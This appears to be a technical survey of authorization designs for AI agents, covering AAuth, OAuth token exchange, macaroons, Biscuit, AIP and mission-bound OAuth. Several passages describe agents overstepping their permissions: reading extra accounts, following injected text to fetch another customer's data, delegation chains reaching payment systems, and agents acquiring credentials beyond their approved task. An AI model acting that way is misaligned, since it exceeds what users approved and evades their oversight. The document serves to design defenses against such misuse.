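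### The renewal brief with a person server

Suppose the customer-records server uses PS-asserted access and the account manager's employer runs the PS. Her assistant has never called this server before.

1. The assistant requests the customer's account. It signs the request and presents its agent token, which also names its PS.
2. The server verifies the assistant's identity but refuses the request. Its reply includes a resource token, addressed to the PS, for permission to read accounts.
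3. The assistant checks the resource token and forwards it to the PS, along with a short justification that mentions the renewal brief.
4. The account manager is in a meeting, so the PS has the assistant check back periodically. When she sees the request, she asks why it covers every account. The assistant can explain, or return to the server for a narrower resource token.
5. She approves the request, and the PS issues an auth token that works only at this server and only with the assistant's key.
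6. The assistant repeats its first request with the auth token. The server verifies the token and the signature, then applies its own rules about what she may see.

The assistant must return to the tool server for a new resource token after an hour at most. AAuth has no refresh tokens, so the vendor can change its requirements at each renewal. If the account manager has already approved the same access for the same task, the PS should reuse her decision instead of prompting her again.

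Each of these elements drops something that OAuth's ordinary flow takes for granted:

| Element of AAuth | OAuth assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| Agent token | The client already has an identifier that the authorization server accepts |
| Signed requests | Whoever holds a token may use it |
| Resource token | The tool server only checks tokens |
| Person server | The service's own authorization server asks for consent |
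| Justification and questions | A list of scopes tells the user enough |
| Delayed answer | The user is present when the client asks |
| Renewal through the tool server | The tool server has no part in renewing access |

AAuth also removes the authorization code. The assistant gets its token directly from the PS with a signed request, so there is no code for a mix-up attack to divert.

An attacker could still carry out a form of session fixation by starting a request and sending someone else the link to approve it. Hardt's basic defense is for the PS to show the recipient the agent, the server and the scope, which helps only if she notices that the request isn't hers. He considers it safer for the PS to contact her directly, for example with a phone notification. The PS must also tie each agent to exactly one person, which should stop her from approving a request by an agent that already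 belongs to someone else.

The last step of the example assumes that the vendor already knows who runs the PS. AAuth keeps each PS's users separate, so a tool server can accept users from an unfamiliar PS without letting a dishonest one pass off its own user as another PS's. The server treats anyone it doesn't recognize as a new user. That suits the market-data supplier, which can open an account for her. But the customer-records vendor already holds her company's data, and a new user has no right to see it. Somebody must first tell the vendor that this PS acts for her employer. AAuth therefore removes the need to tell a vendor about a PS in advance when an agent is opening a new account, but not when it is requesting data that someone else has already entrusted to the vendor.

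### Adding a mission

Hardt proposes an optional "mission," a description in ordinary language of what the agent intends to accomplish. This would identify the renewal brief as the task, which permission to read accounts does not. The assistant might propose to prepare a brief for one customer's renewal, using that customer's account and current market prices, without changing any records. The account manager can question or edit this proposal before the PS approves it.

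From then on, the assistant's requests include a reference to the mission, made up of the PS's address and a cryptographic hash of the approved mission. Tool servers therefore never receive the mission's text. A server that supports missions copies the reference into its resource tokens, so the PS can check each request for access against the approved task and a log of what the assistant has asked for and reported so far.

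A mission can also cover actions that involve no tool server, such as writing a file. The PS may approve some tools in advance and have the agent ask about others, even if no tool server supports AAuth yet. The agent reports that it has finished by sending a summary, which the user can accept or question.

Ending a mission has a wider effect than revoking a single token. The PS must refuse further requests under that mission and should revoke the tokens it has already supplied. If Alice's assistant had planned her picnic as a mission, she could have cancelled all its permissions at once.

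Karl McGuinness had argued that AAuth was a better starting point for agents than OAuth but still needed a lasting record of the approved task. After Hardt added missions to the published protocol, McGuinness conceded in *AAuth now has a mission layer* that his earlier claim was "no longer accurate as written". In a later profile, *Mission bound AAuth*, he takes AAuth's missions as given and relates them to his own model, which he also applies to OAuth.

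McGuinness's remaining objection is that a tool server can identify which mission a request belongs to but can't determine whether the mission permits it. He imagines an agent whose mission is to coordinate a vendor's onboarding. It delegates part of the work to a procurement agent, which delegates to a financial agent, which ends up operating live payment systems. Each decision by the PS seems reasonable given the mission's wording, and the log records every step. But nobody can prove that the last agent exceeded its authority, because the mission never defined that authority precisely. McGuinness wants the PS to turn the approved text into a structured set of permitted actions that every server could check in the same way.

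Hardt replies that earlier attempts to do this across organizations didn't scale. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests require each client and server to agree on a structure for every kind of request. User-Managed Access, an earlier system for sharing data between organizations, stalled because the organizations couldn't agree on what permissions meant. He would leave fixed rules to scopes and have the PS handle questions such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Either a person or an AI model acting for an organization could answer these questions.

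He also rejects a rule that each agent in a chain may receive only part of the previous agent's authority. A flight-booking service, for example, has to charge a card through a payment processor, which the traveller's own agent could never do directly. McGuinness finds this position defensible for work that spans organizations, and agrees that nobody yet has enough experience to standardize a universal vocabulary. The failures Hardt cites are good evidence that it is too early to standardize one, but he offers no evidence that a person or a model can judge prose missions reliably.

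The PS also evaluates only requests for tokens and doesn't see the calls an agent makes with a token it already has. Once the assistant has permission to read accounts, it could read three extra ones within the hour, and the PS would have no record of this unless the assistant reported it. The vendor could narrow this gap by requiring a new auth token for each account, so that the PS could ask why the brief needed it.

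Ending a mission also doesn't guarantee that the work stops. In McGuinness's example, a user discovers that her agent is about to export a large amount of data and ends the mission at once. The PS revokes the token, but the export service has already queued the request and carries it out. McGuinness also notes that a compliance officer can't pause a mission during an investigation, because a mission is either active or permanently over. Hardt thinks it is cleaner to end the mission and approve a new one, because the PS has no way to notify a waiting agent that it may resume.

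### The cost of new infrastructure

Developers would have to build a lot to support AAuth. Someone would have to operate the agent providers and person servers, agents would have to sign every request, and tool servers would have to verify the signatures. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman distinguished practical short-term work on existing OAuth deployments from replacing infrastructure, which he said could take nearly a decade.

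Hardt answers that each party can start using AAuth on its own. A tool server that doesn't recognize AAuth ignores the signature and keeps using its existing authorization, and one that does can support both methods. In the April 2026 version, *AAuth-Protocol*, he described AAuth as a complement to OAuth, which he still considered right where clients register in advance and fixed scopes work well.

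This makes the first steps fairly easy, but they also bring the smallest benefits. An agent and a tool server can replace an API key by themselves. The assistant, the PS and the server must all support AAuth before the account manager can give consent in one place and have each server's request judged against her task.

### A server that sees every request

A PS receives the details of every access request that passes through it, including the tool server, the scope and any mission. For someone who uses agents throughout the day, these could amount to a detailed record of her work and private life. Hardt himself calls the PS a high-value target. An attacker who stole its signing key could impersonate its users at every tool server that accepts that PS.

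McGuinness adds that the PS becomes a critical dependency for every authorization decision in a chain of agents. Auth tokens last at most an hour and AAuth has no refresh tokens, so a PS outage would, within an hour, cut its agents off from any server that uses PS-asserted access.

Hardt offers several safeguards. Users can move to another PS at any time, and a PS can leave sign-in or policy decisions to other services they choose. The PS should also give each tool server a different pseudonym for the same user, so that two servers can't combine their records by comparing tokens. Anyone who wants no central record can use the modes that don't involve a PS, but must then deal with each service separately.

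These safeguards help some people more than others. The account manager probably wouldn't choose her PS at work, since her employer counts as the "person" there. The freelancer could choose hers, but she would benefit only if several trustworthy operators competed for her. In June, Hardt counted just three AAuth deployments, with four more on the way.

### A draft that keeps changing

Hardt published revisions 5, 6 and 7 of the draft between 15 and 17 June 2026. Revision 10, from August, contains conflicting rules about self-hosted agents. One passage lets such an agent act as its own provider, while the design notes require every agent to have a separate provider.

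In September Hardt released revision 11, which renames most of the access modes and adds a fifth mode, person identity, with a new type of token. It also adds a procedure for updating missions, which revision 10 treated as unchangeable. The design notes explain why AAuth no longer has a delegation-chain field and why tool servers no longer receive agents' identifiers, both of which revision 10 put in the auth token. If the rule on identifiers stays, the customer-records vendor may have to ask the PS which agent opened the three extra accounts.

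Some of this instability is healthy. The operator of a working fleet of agents sent Hardt eleven change requests with *AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* (2026), and Hardt responded to them. AAuth is also an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which may bring further changes. But anyone who builds on the current draft may have to rebuild later, and security researchers have had little time to study any one version. Fett and colleagues published the mix-up attack four years after Hardt's OAuth standard was finished, and AAuth is still a draft.

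## The case for tokens that can only be narrowed

Hardt rejects the rule that each agent in a chain may receive only part of the previous agent's authority. Other engineers base their designs on that rule, following the capability tradition that began in operating-systems research in the 1960s. In a capability system, a program can perform an action only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. Any holder can restrict the token, which engineers call attenuation, and pass on the restricted copy without contacting the issuer. Nobody who receives the copy can widen it.

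Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, argues that attenuation, or narrowing a token's authority, suits agents because they split a job into steps and delegate some of them to other agents. A token broad enough for the whole job carries more authority than any single step needs, and an agent can misuse the excess if it follows injected text or makes a mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples: an agent asked to summarize something shouldn't inherit permission to change it, and one allowed to read a web page shouldn't be able to submit forms there.

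Niyikiza, whose company Tenuo has built a working version of the design, also sees it as a defense against the confused deputy problem, in which someone else picks the target and the deputy supplies the authority. If whoever assigns the task writes the target into the token, the agent has no wider authority of its own to misuse. Niyikiza concedes that an attacker can still steer an agent among the targets its token covers, so the last token in a chain should cover as few as the task permits.

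### How a macaroon works

The best-known token of this kind is the macaroon. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, working mostly at Google, designed it as a safer variant of the browser cookie (*Macaroons*, 2014). It contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code, produces the signature. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

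The server that issues the macaroon picks a secret key *K* and a random identifier *id*, and computes the first signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

Anyone who adds a restriction *c*ᵢ uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The new macaroon contains the identifier, every restriction so far and only the latest signature. To check it, the server recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

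### Two hand-offs in the renewal brief

Suppose the customer-records server issues macaroons. The account manager's assistant gets one that only allows reading. The assistant calls a research agent to look into the customer, and the research agent calls a contract agent to summarize the current contract.

| Holder | Restrictions in its macaroon | Signature it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read only | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only") |
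| Research agent | Read only; this customer | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "this customer") |
| Contract agent | Read only; this customer; contract only | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "contract only") |

Suppose hidden instructions lead the contract agent to request another customer's contract. It could delete "this customer" from the list, but the server would then compute the signature as HMAC(*s*₁, "contract only"). The contract agent can't produce that signature without *s*₁, which the assistant never passed on. It holds only *s*₃, and working back to *s*₁ would mean recovering an HMAC key. Adding "any customer" to the list doesn't help, because the server still checks the older restriction.

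The assistant keeps *s*₁ and can still open every account, so the arrangement protects the vendor best when the agents that read text from outsiders hold the narrowest macaroons.

A restriction can also require proof from a third party. For example, the assistant could require fresh confirmation from the company's sign-in service that the account manager is still logged in. That confirmation is itself a macaroon and may last only seconds. The customer-records server can verify it without any relationship with the sign-in service.

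These computations are fast. On the processor that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common public-key method, took 458. The drawback is that checking a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone who has *K* can make a macaroon with no restrictions. This is harmless if one server both issues and checks the tokens. In MCP, however, the authorization server issues the tokens and the tool server checks them, so the tool server would have to either hold the authorization server's secret or send that server each token to check.

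Birgisson and colleagues had already suggested turning OAuth's tokens into macaroons. Madden (2024), in a talk also titled *Macaroons*, showed how OAuth's existing fields for scope, audience and expiry can serve as restrictions. He gave the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Two later designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a server can check a token without being able to forge one:

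| | Macaroon | Biscuit | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | The issuer's secret key | Public and private key pairs | Key pairs tied to decentralized identifiers, which parties can create for themselves |
| Who can check a token | The issuer, or a service that shares its secret | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone who can find the signers' public keys |
| Policy language | Conditions that each service defines | Datalog, a small logic language | Named permissions, such as one for reading a file |

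In Biscuit, each holder appends a signed block of facts, rules and checks to the token (*Vouchsafe*, 2026). A block could, for example, allow a tool only if the agent that delegated the task belongs to the company. In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), each hand-off wraps the previous signed token inside a new one. Prakash (2026) says in *AIP* that these nested tokens grow with the square of the number of hand-offs and that UCAN's permissions can't express budgets or time limits.

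Prakash, who has a competing design, is too hard on macaroons. He considers their restrictions too simple for time limits, but Birgisson and colleagues use time limits in their own examples.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash considers Biscuit the best of the existing designs but points out that it is only a token format. His Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds agent identities and rules for carrying tokens in MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents that assign each other tasks. A long-lived agent has an identity at its operator's web domain. A temporary one uses its public key as its identity, so nobody has to register it.

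For a single call, AIP uses an ordinary signed token of 356 bytes. For a chain it uses Biscuit, and Prakash traces an example:

1. A person's system signs the first block, which allows a search tool and an email tool, a budget of $5, up to three hand-offs and 30 minutes.
2. The person's agent appends a block that names a specialist agent, allows only the search tool and lowers the budget to $1. It must also give a reason for the hand-off.
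3. The specialist calls the search server over MCP, with the token in an extra header. The server verifies every signature and checks the call against every block.
4. The specialist may append a final block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. By default, nobody else verifies this block.

In A2A, the task's metadata contains the token, and the receiving agent can delegate again if it hasn't reached the limit on hand-offs. In MCP, the token has a separate header, so a server could use OAuth to authenticate the connection and AIP to verify the delegation chain behind it.

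Prakash tested six kinds of attack, 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while plain signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. Plain tokens have no field for a hand-off limit or a reason, so they didn't stop attacks that exceeded the limit or left the reason blank. The test is good evidence that the software enforces AIP's rules, but it doesn't show much about attacks the rules weren't written for. *InterSAGE* (2026), a paper proposing a rival protocol, describes one such attack, in which an agent's operator widens its capabilities. AIP misses this because it assumes a single issuer.

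The measured overhead was small. Checking a single-call token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each hand-off added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took under a millisecond. An MCP call took 0.301 milliseconds without authentication and 0.523 with AIP's single-call token. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%.

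These tests all ran on one laptop-class machine, with no network between the parties. Prakash compared AIP against plain signed tokens and against no authentication, but not against OAuth. The results therefore support the claim that the cryptography takes little time, but they don't establish that AIP would be faster than OAuth. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) also supports the claim about cryptography, reporting that another system, cA2A, needed about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-off.

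### OAuth's own answer

The token exchange that Jones and colleagues standardized in 2020 already lets an agent trade its token for a narrower one. Before delegating to the contract agent, the research agent would send its token to the authorization server and request one that covers only the contract. The server can refuse the hand-off, and because its operator defined the scopes, it can check whether the new token is narrower. The new token can be an ordinary access token, so the tool server needs no new software. In Jones and colleagues' example, the new token lasts one minute.

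Niyikiza objects that every hand-off then requires a request to the authorization server and fails if that server is down. The added delay is hardly a problem, since the model calls in Prakash's test took more than a second on average. The objection is stronger when a chain of hand-offs crosses organizations, because no single authorization server can approve every step unless the organizations have arranged it beforehand.

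The actor field ("act") of a token issued through token exchange can list the agents in the chain, so Prakash is wrong that the exchange leaves no record of it. But the record doesn't limit anything, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain from narrowing it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that OAuth has no common rules for extending or validating the record from one exchange to the next.

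According to the IETF's minutes, George Fletcher, who has collected more than 70 documents on agents and delegation, told the OAuth group in June that agents need a more capable mechanism than "sub" and "act.sub". These fields identify the user and the party acting for her. The 2020 standard supports his view because it restricts the actor field to identity information. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning there, so the field can name the contract agent but can't limit it to one contract. Fletcher suggested adding layers on top of the existing fields so that simple cases could stay simple.

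He also co-wrote *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF draft for requests that pass through many services inside one company. A single issuing service signs a short-lived token that describes the user, the calling program and the request, and none of the other services can alter it. If the customer-records vendor used these tokens, its storage system could confirm that a request for a contract began with the account manager.

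This protects the description of the request but does not narrow authority. Prakash criticizes *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a draft that extends the design, for giving the last service the same authority as the first. Transaction tokens also work only among systems that share an issuing service. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) would let a service trade one for a grant to use at another organization, much as the assistant uses an ID-JAG.

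Fletcher found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. Some would bring capability ideas into OAuth itself. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, including Parecki, 2026) adds a verifiable record of each hand-off to OAuth's tokens. *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) goes further and lets a server check offline that every grant is no wider than the one before. So a developer who wants tokens that can only be narrowed may not have to leave OAuth.

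### Whether a server can tell that a scope has shrunk

Suppose the research agent's token has the scope "accounts.read" and the contract agent's has "crm.basic". The names don't show which scope is narrower, and only the vendor that defined the scopes can say.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* includes a proof that a chain of narrowing grants can't increase authority. If *C*ᵢ is the set of actions that grant *i* allows, and each set lies within the one before it, then the last must lie within the first:

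*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀

The proof assumes that each token lists its capabilities instead of a scope name, and that the server checking the token can evaluate them. Most OAuth tokens today would not meet the first condition.

Macaroons avoid the comparison because earlier restrictions stay in the token and the server checks every one. They still require a common vocabulary, since a server can't enforce a restriction, such as "this customer", that it can't interpret. The customer-records vendor could define that vocabulary for its own macaroons, but the assistant would have to use a different one for the market-data server.

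Niyikiza's tokens do need the comparison, because each new token restates what its holder may do. It lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments with a few standard types of constraint:

| Constraint on an argument | When a new constraint of the same type is no wider |
|---|---|
| Exact value | It names the same value |
| Range of numbers | It lies within the old range |
| List of allowed values | It contains only values from the old list |
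| List of forbidden values | It keeps every value from the old list |

A server can apply these rules without interpreting what an argument means, and it must refuse the request if it encounters a type of constraint it doesn't recognize. This is a good partial answer to Hardt's complaint that organizations never agree on what permissions mean. They would only have to agree on the names of tools and arguments, which a tool server has to give its clients anyway.

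But narrowing a token doesn't necessarily limit what a tool does with it. If the vendor's tool returns a customer's subsidiaries along with the customer, a token restricted to one account number gives access to more data than the assistant intended. Niyikiza leaves each tool responsible for connecting its arguments to the right data. The comparison rules are also new, and their formal verification was still in progress in June. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds several proposals converging on attenuation but calls this an intuition shared by a few early sources. There is still no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for machines in terms that users can also understand.

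Shared budgets pose another problem. If the assistant may spend $100 on market data and gives each of two agents a token for $100, both tokens pass the comparison, but together the agents can spend $200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that offline narrowing can't settle who owns a shared budget. AIP has this limitation too, because Prakash treats each budget as a ceiling for one token and leaves other software to add up the spending.

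Hardt's flight-booking example raises a different difficulty, because the booking service has to charge a card in a way the traveller's agent never could. The service could hold a second token from the payment processor. Attenuation allows this because the rule applies to each token separately, so a program can gain authority by collecting tokens from several sources. But the processor would receive only the second token, and the traveller's limits are in the first.

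### Leaked tokens

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies the contract agent's macaroon can read the contract until the macaroon expires. Niyikiza's tokens require proof of possession, which means the caller must sign the tool's name and the arguments with the private key that matches the last token in the chain.

Neil Madden raised a problem with this design on the OAuth group's mailing list. The contract agent must present the earlier tokens as well as its own to prove where its authority came from, so it has a copy of the assistant's much broader token, which is still valid. Madden asked what would stop the agent from using that token. He also asked why Niyikiza hadn't chosen macaroons, whose recipients never get the earlier signatures.

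Niyikiza (2026) answered that the assistant's token stays valid on purpose, because an agent often delegates to several others while continuing its own work. A copy of the token is useless without the assistant's private key. Macaroons wouldn't work because the server checking a chain would need the issuer's secret, and that server often belongs to a different organization that shouldn't hold it.

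The reply works as long as each agent has its own key, which Niyikiza's protocol assumes but can't enforce. If a platform ran all three agents with one key, the contract agent could use any token in the chain. The survey on shared API keys suggests this assumption may often be false.

### Revocation along a chain

If the account manager cancels the renewal brief, the cancellation won't reach a server that checks tokens offline. Niyikiza considers this an unavoidable consequence of not depending on an authorization server, and leaves revoking individual tokens out of the draft. Prakash's first version has no working revocation either.

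Prakash and Niyikiza both recommend short token lifetimes. Prakash suggests less than an hour, and Niyikiza suggests that the last token in a chain expire after about one tool call. This limits the damage from the contract agent, but the assistant's token has to last as long as the job. For the agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee, somebody would have to keep renewing the first token or issue one that a thief could use for weeks.

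Other designs look up whether a token is still valid. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that checks every link in the chain for revocation without relying on earlier results. In *xChk* (2026), revocation passes down to all descendants, so cancelling the research agent's authority would also cut off the contract agent. Ibrahim and Li would keep delegations in a live record that the server consults at each request. An administrator could then narrow an agent's authority after granting it, which can't be done by changing a token that has already been issued. Macaroons allow a compromise in which the assistant requires fresh proof from a revocation service for sensitive requests and lets the rest go through offline.

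These remedies bring back some of the dependence on an online service that offline tokens were meant to remove. Token exchange doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange leaves the original token valid and creates no close link between it and the new one, so revoking the first doesn't generally revoke the second. An authorization server could add that link, because it issued both tokens and can keep a record of them. The issuer of a macaroon has no such record, because it wasn't involved when the research agent and the contract agent received their macaroons.

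## The case for tying authority to a task and checking every call

An authorization server that kept its own records could revoke every token in a chain, but OAuth gives it no standard way to identify which tokens serve the same task. Karl McGuinness thinks this is the main thing OAuth lacks for agents. The server issues an access token before the agent has decided on its next step, so the token can't show whether a given call serves the user's request. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how, as a result, every token can be valid and every request within its permissions while nothing checks whether the agent is still doing the work its user approved.

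McGuinness's proposal has two layers. In the first, the authorization server records the approved task, which he calls a Mission, and issues tokens only while that record is active. In the second, a separate check compares each consequential call with the record before the call runs. McGuinness considers the first layer enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but he thinks an agent that takes consequential actions on its own needs both. His Missions include an exact list of permissions, whereas Missions in Hardt's AAuth are mostly prose.

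### What a Mission records

Suppose the account manager's employer runs an authorization server whose tokens both tool servers accept. Her assistant sends a proposal directly to the authorization server, so that nothing in the browser can alter it. The proposal includes the goal in ordinary language, the tool servers the assistant needs and a time when the work should end. It may also include specific permissions.

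The authorization server treats the proposal as untrusted. It works out a list of permissions under the company's policy, shows the list to the account manager and, if she agrees, creates a record:

| Part of the record | For the renewal brief | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prepare a brief for this customer's renewal meeting | The assistant's proposal |
| Permissions | Read this customer's account; look up market prices | The authorization server, under company policy |
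| User and approver | The account manager, in both roles | Her sign-in |
| Agent | The assistant's client identifier | OAuth registration |
| Expiry | Six o'clock today | The assistant's proposal |
| State | Active | The authorization server |

Only the Mission's state can change afterwards. A manager or administrator may approve a Mission on the user's behalf, but the record names a single approver, so a company that wants two approvals has to collect the second one elsewhere.

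The approval page must show the permissions themselves, because the account manager can't tell from the goal alone which accounts the assistant may open. The goal also grants no authority. Text that the assistant reads later can't add permissions, because any wider permission needs a new approval.

The authorization server also computes a SHA-256 hash of the proposal and another of the permissions, so an auditor can detect later edits to either. McGuinness acknowledges that the hashes can't prove that the account manager understood what she approved, or that the page displayed it accurately.

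### How tokens depend on the Mission

Each access token contains the permissions it grants, the Mission's identifier, the name of the server that issued the Mission and the hash of the approved permissions. A tool server can enforce the permissions from the token alone. Before the authorization server issues or renews a token, it confirms that the Mission is still active and that each permission in the token falls within an approved one. That comparison has three parts:

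1. The new permission applies to the same resource as the approved one, or to something beneath it if the approved permission extends that far.
2. It allows no additional actions.
3. It keeps every limit in the approved permission, at the same value or a stricter one.

McGuinness defines five limits that any server can compare in the same way, including a maximum payment and a recipient's internet domain. None of them restricts access to one customer, so the employer and the customer-records vendor would have to agree on that limit themselves. A tool server that supports Missions must refuse a request if it doesn't recognize a limit. But an older server that reads only scopes would ignore the limit and might let the assistant open every account.

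A Mission ends when it expires or when the user, the approver or an administrator revokes it. The authorization server then stops issuing and renewing tokens for it. Existing tokens, which last five minutes in McGuinness's example, keep working until they expire unless the tool server checks the Mission's state on each request.

The core draft has no state for finished work, so if the assistant completes the brief at noon, its Mission stays active until six unless somebody revokes it. The core draft also provides no way to pause a Mission. McGuinness had criticized AAuth for the same gap, and he adds a pause in a companion document.

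The shared identifier makes it easier to stop a task and to investigate it. According to *The Mission Model*, revoking the Mission once stops new tokens at every service that relies on it, and an investigator can use the Mission's identifier to match up those services' logs. If the assistant had opened three extra accounts, the investigator could see what it had requested from the market-data server during the same task.

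### Rich Authorization Requests and their extensions

OAuth can already describe permissions in detail through Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a standard from May 2023, and McGuinness uses RAR's format for a Mission's list of permissions. But RAR "does not carry a task," as *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* puts it. If the account manager approved one such permission at each tool server, nothing in RAR would connect the two permissions or end them together.

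OAuth refresh tokens and consent records don't bind the client to an approved task either. A consent record proves that someone agreed to something, but it doesn't control the work that follows.

Several drafts extend RAR or access tokens. One puts rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies, inside a RAR permission, so the receiving service can apply conditions that a list of actions can't express. But the Cedar draft has no method for telling whether one set of rules is narrower than another, so under McGuinness's design the authorization server must pass the rules on exactly as approved and can't delegate them to another agent. Another proposal links RAR permissions to a task and notifies services when someone revokes it. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026) adds the task's identifier, purpose and sensitivity to the access token.

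McGuinness argues that related proposals each supply one property of a Mission, such as the link to a task, without combining it with a lasting record that controls whether the server issues tokens. He describes the difference fairly, but a company that runs all the servers could get much the same result by keeping its own table of tasks and tokens. A standard record would help most when several companies have to recognize the same task. His design is less developed for that case. The core draft covers one organization's authorization server, and a companion draft extends it by a single hop to another organization's.

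He would use OAuth unchanged, without Missions, if an agent makes a single request or its permission lasts exactly as long as its task.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

The second layer of McGuinness's proposal checks individual calls. It splits the work between a policy enforcement point, which can stop a call, and a policy decision point, which applies the rules to decide whether the call is allowed. Security engineers were using this division long before AI agents existed, because it lets a company keep its rules in one place while many tool servers and gateways enforce them.

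The enforcement point and the decision point need a common interface if they come from different vendors. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard that the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group completed in January, defines one. The enforcement point sends a query about whether a subject may perform an action on a resource in a given context, and the decision point returns an answer. Neither depends on how the other works internally, and the standard doesn't prescribe a language for writing the rules. Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts the standard for the Dutch government, so interest extends beyond companies that sell agents.

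In *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, McGuinness applies this arrangement to Missions by putting the enforcement point at the last component that can still prevent the action. That component is the server itself for a call to the customer-records server, and the program that runs the agent for a file on the account manager's laptop. Hiding a forbidden tool from the agent's list isn't enough, because the agent might still call it. If the agent can also reach the data by another route, such as a direct database connection, the company can't claim to check every call that reaches the data.

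By default, McGuinness would require an authorization decision when the agent reads a user's data, but not for planning steps or reads from a cache. For a payment, an email or a change to a record, the decision also covers the exact arguments. The decision point includes a hash of them in its permission, and the enforcement point recomputes the hash just before acting, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and send a different one.

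### A request the Mission doesn't cover

Suppose the account manager's Mission lets the assistant read one customer's account, and the assistant tries to open another. Before returning any data, the customer-records server sends a question to the employer's decision point. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "account-manager" },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
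  "resource": { "type": "customer", "id": "another-customer" },
  "context": {
    "mission": { "mission_id": "renewal-brief" },
    "actor":   { "client_id": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The decision point finds the Mission, sees that it covers a different customer and replies:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reasons": ["customer not covered by this Mission"],
    "access_request": { "template": "mission_expansion" }
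  }
}
```

AuthZEN defines the four parts of the question and the true-or-false decision. McGuinness added the fields for the Mission, the agent and the access request, so an ordinary AuthZEN product might not support them. The question lists the account manager and the assistant separately, so the employer can see in its log that an agent made the request on her behalf.

The last line of the reply means the assistant may ask for more authority. If the account manager agrees, the authorization server creates a new Mission to replace the old one. The decision point shouldn't offer this option when it refuses a request for another reason, such as suspected fraud or an absolute ban.

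This check partly resolves the earlier puzzle of the three extra accounts. If the account manager wanted a price comparison, she could have approved a Mission that covered those accounts. Without that approval, the decision point refuses the requests, even if the assistant has a valid token that covers them.

But the decision point checks the call against what she approved, without any information about why the assistant made it. Once the comparison is part of the Mission, a stranger's text could still lead the assistant to open those accounts for another purpose. If the Mission allows the assistant to read the customer's contract price and to query the market-data supplier, it also couldn't stop the assistant from including that price in a query. McGuinness concedes that his rules can't express "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents".

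### When a call returns new authority

Some calls give an agent authority that didn't exist when the user approved the task. For example, the assistant might have permission to open a trial account with the market-data supplier, which then sends back a new API key. Approval to open the account doesn't specify what the assistant may do with the key.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, call this the "post-fulfillment activation gap". In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, payment, OAuth scope and delivery receipt all pass their checks, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor that checks only the transaction's records can't make this decision safely, because a harmless purchase and a dangerous one may leave identical records.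 A spending limit doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can sign up for free services under several names, and a refund can return the money while leaving a credential working.

Their design separates receiving a resource from being able to use it:

1. The agent proposes an acquisition.
2. The system reserves whatever the agent will spend.
3. The system sends the request to the provider.
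4. A broker puts whatever comes back into quarantine.
5. A resolver reads the provider's authenticated records to find out what the resource can actually do.
6. A monitor decides whether to activate it for this task.

The agent receives a reference to the credential rather than the raw credential. The reference works only through the broker, which checks again at each use. The activation decision also depends on everything else the agent has acquired. A policy might let an agent hold a key for reading sensitive data or a key for publishing, but not both. A monitor that examined each key separately would approve both.

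Zhu and Wang tested a reference version on 60 scripted sequences involving five kinds of resource. It accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, they connected MCP client components from Codex and Gemini to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorized container.

These tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but weak evidence of how often real agents acquire more authority than their users intended, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases in advance. The proofs assume that every acquisition and every use passes through the broker, and that the provider's records are authentic. The design doesn't cover providers that insist on handing a key directly to the agent. Zhu and Wang audited five sources and found no single item that supplied all the information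 needed for an activation decision, so adopters would probably have to combine evidence from several places.

### Delegation as a live relationship

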